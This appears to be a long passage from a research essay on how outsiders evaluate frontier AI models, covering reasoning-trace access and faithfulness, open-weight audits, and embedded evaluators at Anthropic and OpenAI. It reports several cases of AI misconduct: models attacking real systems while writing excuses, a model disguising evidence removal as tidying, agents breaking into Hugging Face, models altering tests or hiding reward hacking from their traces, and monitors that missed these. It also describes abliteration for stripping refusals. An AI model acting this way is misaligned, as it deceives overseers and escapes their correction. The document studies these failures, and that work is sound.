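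Anthropic's own checks had missed the problem because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Evaluation awareness does not explain the failure. Good test results are weak evidence about situations the testers did not anticipate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing the uncertainty these incidents had created.

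### Who can read the reasoning

Reasoning traces were central to all of this work. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood the incident without them. AISI had full traces from every model it compared, whereas customers often get only a summary. AISI itself ran most of its exercises on Mythos 5 and Opus 5 with summarised reasoning, and ran each model another 100 times with the full text to study how they reasoned.

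When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning traces from users. One reason was that a competitor could use the traces to train its own model. Another was that OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for signs of trouble, which works best if nobody has trained the model to make them look acceptable. A company that publishes its traces has more reason to train its model that way, and bad reasoning might then disappear from the traces but continue to affect the model's behaviour.

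That concern is reasonable, and the same damage can happen by accident. Basckeira reports in *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* that an error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the code that scored it in about 8 per cent of training episodes. But neither of OpenAI's reasons applies strongly to an evaluator who reads traces in confidence. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts of the July incident while a larger group read redacted ones.

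### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Even a complete trace may omit what caused the answer, or give a reason that had no influence on it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace would mention it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

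The researchers also trained models on questions where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a high score. The models learned to choose that answer in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the set-ups they mentioned doing so in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. In those set-ups, an overseer reading only the reasoning would have missed nearly all the cheating.

A reasoning trace can also contain invented work. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a calculation involving the cosine of a large number, and told it that the answer was probably 4. The model wrote a value for the cosine that led to 4. Their attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. This is a rare case in which examining a network's internals exposed a false account of how the model reached a particular answer.

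These models are old, and the hints were artificial. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to express as a rate. While training a version of Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for grader awareness using English descriptions of the model's activations and a program that searched its reasoning traces. The program flagged far fewer episodes than the descriptions did. Some of the difference may be due to false statements, which are common in the descriptions. The program also searched only for an indirect sign of grader awareness, references to instructions that didn't exist. In another case, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview presented the removal of evidence as innocent tidying, while a description of its activations called it a "cleanup to avoid detection".

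The replays of the July incident show something similar without using activations. Among runs in which a model continued the attack, the share whose traces mentioned possible harm to real people ranged from 11 to 57 per cent across models. In the other runs, the model may not have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing it down, and a reader cannot tell which from the trace.

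Anthropic's September assessment corrects a claim that the company had made by taking reasoning traces literally. In July, it had said that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models repeatedly wrote in their traces. It later took each piece of evidence from one incident and showed it to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards an excuse for continuing, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

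Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads traces for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same reasoning led it to conclude, wrongly, that no real systems were involved. A classifier that blocks dangerous hacking requests would have stopped the attack, as would Anthropic's new live monitors. Traces are therefore safer to use alongside a record of the model's actions. They may also be getting harder to read, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5's traces were denser and contained more jargon than those of earlier models.

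### What opening the traces would settle

Full access would still let evaluators learn some things they can't learn from outputs. In AISI's exercises, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, so a black-box evaluator would have considered them equally safe. The traces suggest that GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope. Even if some of those reasons are false, an evaluator who reads the traces knows which test to run next on each model.

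With the full traces, outsiders could also check a company's account of an incident. Anthropic had the traces when it made its mistaken claim in July, so secrecy did not cause the mistake, but outside readers might have challenged the claim sooner. The company has since published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident it assessed in September and agreed to give METR wide access to its records. A summary would be a poor substitute for the traces, because a summariser that accepts a model's excuse can leave out the evidence against it.

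An evaluator could not learn from traces how often a model recognises a test without writing so, or whether a stated reason is the real one. Replays can partly check a stated reason, since the evaluator can change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Replays require access to the model as well as its transcripts, and they show which information affects behaviour but not how the network uses it.

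Traces also would not show why the model learned to reason this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they lacked the training records to test the idea. Anthropic searched its own training records as far back as the Claude 4 models and found examples of biased reasoning. But the bias did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a definitive cause.

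## Open-weight models, where much of the secrecy is gone

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power has white-box access to it. The release is a rough natural experiment because it ends secrecy about the weights without making the network easier to explain. If outsiders still can't answer a question about the model, secrecy about the weights is not the reason.

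Developers of open-weight models often still keep the training data secret. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, but described their data briefly, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, also come with their training data and code.

| What an outsider wants to know | Open weights | Fully open model |
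|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Can test it on their own machines | The same |
| Does retraining bring back a suppressed ability? | Can retrain it and see | The same |
| Did the training data include a particular text? | Can only infer it from what the model has memorised | Can search the data |
| Would different training data have changed the behaviour? | Can't repeat the original training | Can repeat it, at great cost |
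| What did the developer's own tests and logs show? | Only what the developer publishes | The same |
| Which internal procedure produced an answer? | Sometimes, in part | The same, with the training text as a further clue |

### Testing without the developer's permission

METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. It produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three, all on Chinese open-weight models, had no company involvement.

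The broadest of the three, from June 2025, covered four DeepSeek models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and estimated its time horizon, the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for a Claude model from October 2024 and 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was released six weeks before the DeepSeek model. These estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for the DeepSeek model is 13 to 64 minutes), but they suggest that DeepSeek was roughly half a year behind. METR also found 15 attempts to cheat in DeepSeek-R1-0528's 1,048 runs. Across the models, cheating mostly meant writing in the expected test answers or changing the tests.

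METR spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance out of each model, and its set-up could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose. METR could have fixed the first problem without anyone's permission by spending more time, but the second would have remained.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) went further and ran the models on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI downloaded the weights and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly. Z.ai could not see CAISI's private test questions or substitute a safer model. Evaluators of closed models need special arrangements to prevent either.

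Z.ai had published no results on hacking, safeguards or whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. CAISI tested all three. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

Outside testing can also correct a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro implied that the model was about two months behind the leading American ones. When CAISI (2026) tested it in April, it put the gap at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the unflattering ones afterwards. Five of them show the pattern:

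| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not | 79% | 63% | 46% |

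The model may have seen some public questions in training, or DeepSeek may have chosen to report benchmarks that favored the model. The hacking challenges are public and the model still did badly on them, so having seen the questions probably isn't the whole explanation. The weights alone can't settle this, but a search of DeepSeek's training data could show whether it included the questions.

Evaluators who depend on someone else's hosting may be unable to run all their tests. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had released the model but not yet its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on a single benchmark and was less precise than their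 estimates for other models.

### What the weights revealed

Chinese developers train their models to censor some political topics, so researchers can study a concealed behaviour that they did not have to create themselves. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 960 questions on 12 such topics with the help of another AI model. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and used 90 of them for the main test.

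Over ten attempts at each question about censored topics, a smaller Qwen model gave 26 per cent of the relevant facts correctly. After the researchers retrained it on honest conversations that contained nothing about those topics, the figure rose to 73 per cent, so the facts must already have been stored in the model. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the 26 per cent is weak evidence of how the model answers in general.

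That experiment required the weights, but some simpler methods did not. Showing a model 16 truthful answers to other questions before asking about a censored topic made its answers much more honest. This also worked on three far larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none of the methods tested removed every false answer. Asking a censored model to judge its own reply as if another model had written it detected false answers nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes did about as well on one Qwen model and worse on the other, and sparse autoencoders added little.

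Casademunt and her co-authors knew which subjects to ask about, but in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried to find differences between models without deciding in advance what to look for. A crosscoder extends a sparse autoencoder to two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text and reconstructs them from three lists of features: those exclusive to the first model, those exclusive to the second, and those they share. Researchers then examine the two exclusive lists.

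Researchers comparing Qwen with Meta's Llama found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature pushed its own model's answers in the expected direction and barely affected the other model. In gpt-oss, they unexpectedly found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

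Most features on the exclusive lists did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so an auditor gets a long list of leads, many of them false. The method also does not show where a feature came from. OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss directly to refuse requests for copyrighted material, or the refusals may be a by-product of other training, and outsiders would need the training records to find out.

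### Inferring the training data

Researchers can sometimes infer what data a model was trained on by studying the model. In 2025 several groups noticed that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the training program rewarded them at random. Llama did not improve in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data already included the problems.

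Researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model the first 60 per cent of each benchmark problem and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.8 per cent. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate was zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady improvement. These results make it hard to attribute Qwen's gains from random rewards to mathematical ability.

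In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used open weights to look for the mechanism that led Qwen to produce newly correct answers after training with faulty rewards. They copied activations from the trained version into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how many of those answers the original recovered. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and then fell sharply, while Llama showed almost no recovery at any layer. They place the trigger for recalling a memorised answer in layers 18 to 20, but that location is less certain than the existence of the effect, because recovery was also high in earlier layers.

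Both studies provide strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained the problems, but neither could identify the documents in which they appeared. If a developer published its training data, a search could settle the question.

Books have attracted similar work because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

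p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each term is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. They counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent. That sounds low, but it requires an average of about 87 per cent for each token, which is very unlikely for text the model has not memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

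Finding memorised text does not always require weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model. But token probabilities let researchers measure memorisation of every passage, including ones the model would rarely produce, so they are better evidence of how much it has memorised.

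### Tracing an answer to its training text

For a fully open model, researchers can look up the source of a phrase directly. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping the longest version of each. A stretch may not run across the end of a sentence or begin or end with part of a word.
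2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To do this it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps those with the lowest results. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens would have 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also merges extracts from the same document.
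5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the whole conversation.

For the first step, the researchers prepare an index in advance, because reading all the training data each time would be far too slow. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. The tool finds where part of the answer would fall in that order, as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The entry that shares the longest opening with it is next to that place, so one lookup finds the longest match. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

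In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the solution, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the data from a late stage of training. The model therefore had an opportunity to learn the step by heart, but the match doesn't show whether it recalled the step or worked it out. Asking for the same kind of calculation with unusual numbers would be a better test.

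Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. The influence of a document d on an answer y would be something like

influence = p(y after training on everything) − p(y after training on everything except d)

Measuring this exactly would require training the model again without d. Some methods estimate it from the gradients used in training, but Liu and colleagues think these methods require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Removing one document may change almost nothing if thousands of others contain the same fact.

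The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it does poorly on longer code when variables have been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model's output is original.

Tracing is more useful for studying a model's text than its behavior. If a model deceived its operator, the tool might find the deceptive sentence in a novel, but the tendency to deceive could come from thousands of training episodes that share no wording with that sentence. Publishing the training data removes the secrecy here, but much of the mechanistic opacity remains.

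### How far this carries over to closed models

The strongest closed models are more capable than any model outsiders can download. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking scores that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A dangerous ability could therefore exist in a closed model for half a year before anyone could study it in an open one. Faults that depend on high capability, such as skilful concealment, may be rarer in the models that outsiders have examined.

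Most of the studies that examined models' internals also used small models. Casademunt and colleagues chose models that would fit on one graphics processor, and did not try retraining or steering on the three largest because of their size. Anyone can download the weights of those three, but few academic groups can afford to experiment on them. This obstacle is the cost of computing, not secrecy or opacity, and public funding could reduce it.

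Scrutiny is uneven too. Chinese models attract government attention partly for political reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that their behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Researchers also study Qwen often, so its long list of known faults may partly reflect how many people have looked for them. The American exceptionalism in Llama suggests that similar searches of Western models would find more faults.

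Finally, open weights come without the developer's internal logs, and releasing them can reduce what the developer knows, because it receives no record of what people do with the model on their own machines. The House committee found that much of the American use of Chinese open-weight models was hard to track. In the earlier sum, some answers about use move from those the developer withholds (D − P) to those nobody has (T − D).

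### Openness and misuse

Publishing weights also gives them to people who want to misuse the model. Anyone who has them can find the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing and remove it from the weights, a technique called abliteration. Casademunt and colleagues did not have to do this themselves, because altered versions of the Qwen models were already available online. CAISI therefore treats the results of its refusal tests on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

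The danger is limited as long as open models are weak, but they are improving. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. If a later model proves more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can stop offering it but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

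An access mandate could let a few evaluators run the same experiments on a closed model as on an open-weight one, without giving attackers a copy. It could also cover the developer's records and staff, which open release does not include. The main advantage of open release is that researchers can examine the model without being appointed, choose their own questions and publish the answers without the developer's approval.

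## Assessments made from inside the companies

In 2026, several frontier developers let small groups of outsiders work on company premises with access to records, staff and closed models, which open-weight releases do not provide. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. No law required these arrangements, so contracts set their terms. Most of these contracts give the company a redaction right, the power to remove information from the evaluator's published report.

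Embedding splits corporate secrecy into two parts. In the earlier sum, D was the number of questions the developer can answer and P the number the public can answer. Let E be the number that an evaluator can answer from the developer's material. Then

D − P = (D − E) + (E − P)

The company withholds some of what it knows from the evaluator, and the evaluator doesn't publish everything it learns. Wider access reduces what the company withholds, but only better publication terms reduce what the evaluator leaves unpublished. An evaluator who has seen the company's evidence can also tell the public which questions the company itself cannot answer, often without giving away a secret.

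### A month with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which makes it the broadest of the 2026 assessments. It examines whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, with full reasoning traces, and to unpublished information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the models were improving. METR also drew on an exercise that tested Anthropic's internal monitoring.

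METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. It expected this second finding to weaken within months. METR assessed companies rather than particular releases, so its conclusions apply to models the public had never used, which disclosure surveys mostly miss.

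METR first wrote a private report for each company, then the public version. The companies chose which unpublished facts METR could use in the public version, but they had no right to block it. Some of METR's earlier contracts had required it to submit reports for approval.

METR describes the pilot's weaknesses frankly. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part, so in principle a fifth company could have joined and left without readers knowing. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also needed to stay on good terms with the companies, so it contested few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these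 choices are understandable, but they all favoured the companies.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

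The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour, so a positive answer would put part of the blame on the test. The agreement excluded everything else, including whether the incident was part of a pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's repairs were adequate.

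Just before the agreement, METR published its own list of what such an investigation needs, which The Decoder summarises. The access OpenAI gave falls short of that list in several places.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, most of them missing a small part |
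| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For the most thorough work, retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |

Secrecy doesn't fully explain the first gap. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. For a time, then, even the company could not answer some questions. The shutdown was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but OpenAI could reverse it in a secure setting if it wanted to know more.

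The amount of material caused a different problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose transcripts they were examining, and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The investigators needed more time, more people or a more reliable assistant, and neither disclosure nor interpretability would have helped much with this problem.

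OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. A paraphrase gives readers less evidence for judging whether a model's stated reason was sincere. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and they acknowledge worrying that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

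Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen or checked OpenAI's account. When Representative Casar asked OpenAI for its logs, the company had referred him to the outside assessment. That assessment excluded the extent of the breach, so it could not replace the logs on that point.

### Promises of employee-like access

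In September 2026 Apollo Research proposed that outside evaluators work inside companies with the access of an employee. Evaluators had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, and Apollo Research pointed out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something close to the access Apollo Research had proposed. Both companies also pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

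Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the contract talks, reports that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

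Both measures would have drawbacks. Employees may speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague is watching, especially at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information. A ban on working at two companies could protect secrets with little disruption if it applied only to individual evaluators. If it applied to whole organisations, it would prevent assessments like the Frontier Risk Report, and there are few qualified organisations to divide among the companies.

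Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto the findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, which would reduce D − E to zero, but it does not promise the public the same understanding.

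OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilot agreements for four assessors. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, and says they will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

The terms vary between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their own controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice the relevant reasoning. Four months is long enough to follow a model through much of its development, as Apollo had proposed.

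Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read full reasoning traces, selected test results and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. It approves each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

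If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what the company refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. This will give readers some measure of D − E, which they never had from the transparency surveys. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Those results will go, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On this point the agreement gives the public less than the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR published its general conclusions about internal models at four companies, including OpenAI.

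Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with safety concerns may be unwilling to have them reported to their employer first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

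The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House Accord but falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. The Accord's pledge to "partner" with evaluators, as Anthropic describes it, sets no level of access, so a company could keep it with a fairly shallow arrangement.

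Transluce's terms meet the minimum conditions on payment and openness in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, and Transluce will report its working conditions in the format of the Forum's AEF-1 standard. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare different companies' terms without relying on words like "employee-like".

The table also includes an assessment METR began at Anthropic in August to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

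| Arrangement | Length | Access | Independence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | One month | Internal models with full traces, unpublished information | Companies could leave silently | Approved unpublished facts; could not block the report |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days | Transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | Unpaid; agreement fixed the questions and dates | Could redact anything not public |
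| Acceleration assessment at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Unpaid; METR controlled methods and conclusions | Could redact anything not public |
| METR's team at Anthropic from October | Continuing | Employee-like, with internal tools | Anthropic chose the evaluator | Can require some redactions; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | OpenAI decides which employees the team can approach freely | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |
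| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | Unpaid; OpenAI approves staff | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If this makes progress much faster, regulators and the companies' own safety teams will have less time to examine each model. Outsiders can't measure the effect on progress accurately because much of the evidence concerns models and experiments they never see.

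METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, surveys and its own forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores.

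The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score designed by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores had risen in two periods:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

A ratio of 1 would mean no change. METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the timeline by using the date when most employees gained access to it. Including more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged trend.

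| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The interval in the first row reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. The second row is wide because the index has to place easy and hard tasks on one scale. Solving the hardest tasks could count as modest progress or a leap, depending on how much harder they are than the rest, and most of these possibilities fit the data about equally well. The lower figure in the third row may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A slow period at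 Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress doubled and the 80 per cent applies to the added speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

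The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since a person can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for a training run to finish.

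In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR used the same access for a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

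### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

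Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the finding with perhaps the most worrying implications. They can examine the benchmark estimates, but METR also relied on evidence they can't see. METR wrote that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up.

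### Which unknowns are secret

METR, which saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how the evidence fit together. The remaining unknowns are therefore due partly to redaction and partly to the difficulty of interpreting the evidence.

| Unknown | Who knows the answer? | Main cause |
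|---|---|---|
| What most of the strongest evidence contains | Anthropic and METR's team | Secrecy |
| What the analysis of bottlenecks found in detail | Anthropic and METR's team | Secrecy |
| The exact rate of acceleration | Nobody | Equally plausible methods give different answers |
| How much of it AI caused | Nobody; Anthropic's staff disagree | Several things changed at once |
| Whether the gains extend to open-ended work | Nobody | Few tests measure such work |
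| Whether the unreleased models' scores would hold up in METR's own tests | Nobody outside Anthropic, if anyone | METR did not run its own tests |

Lifting the redactions would settle the first two rows and let other experts check METR's reasoning on the next three. It probably wouldn't produce a single agreed number, because the people who already have the evidence disagree.

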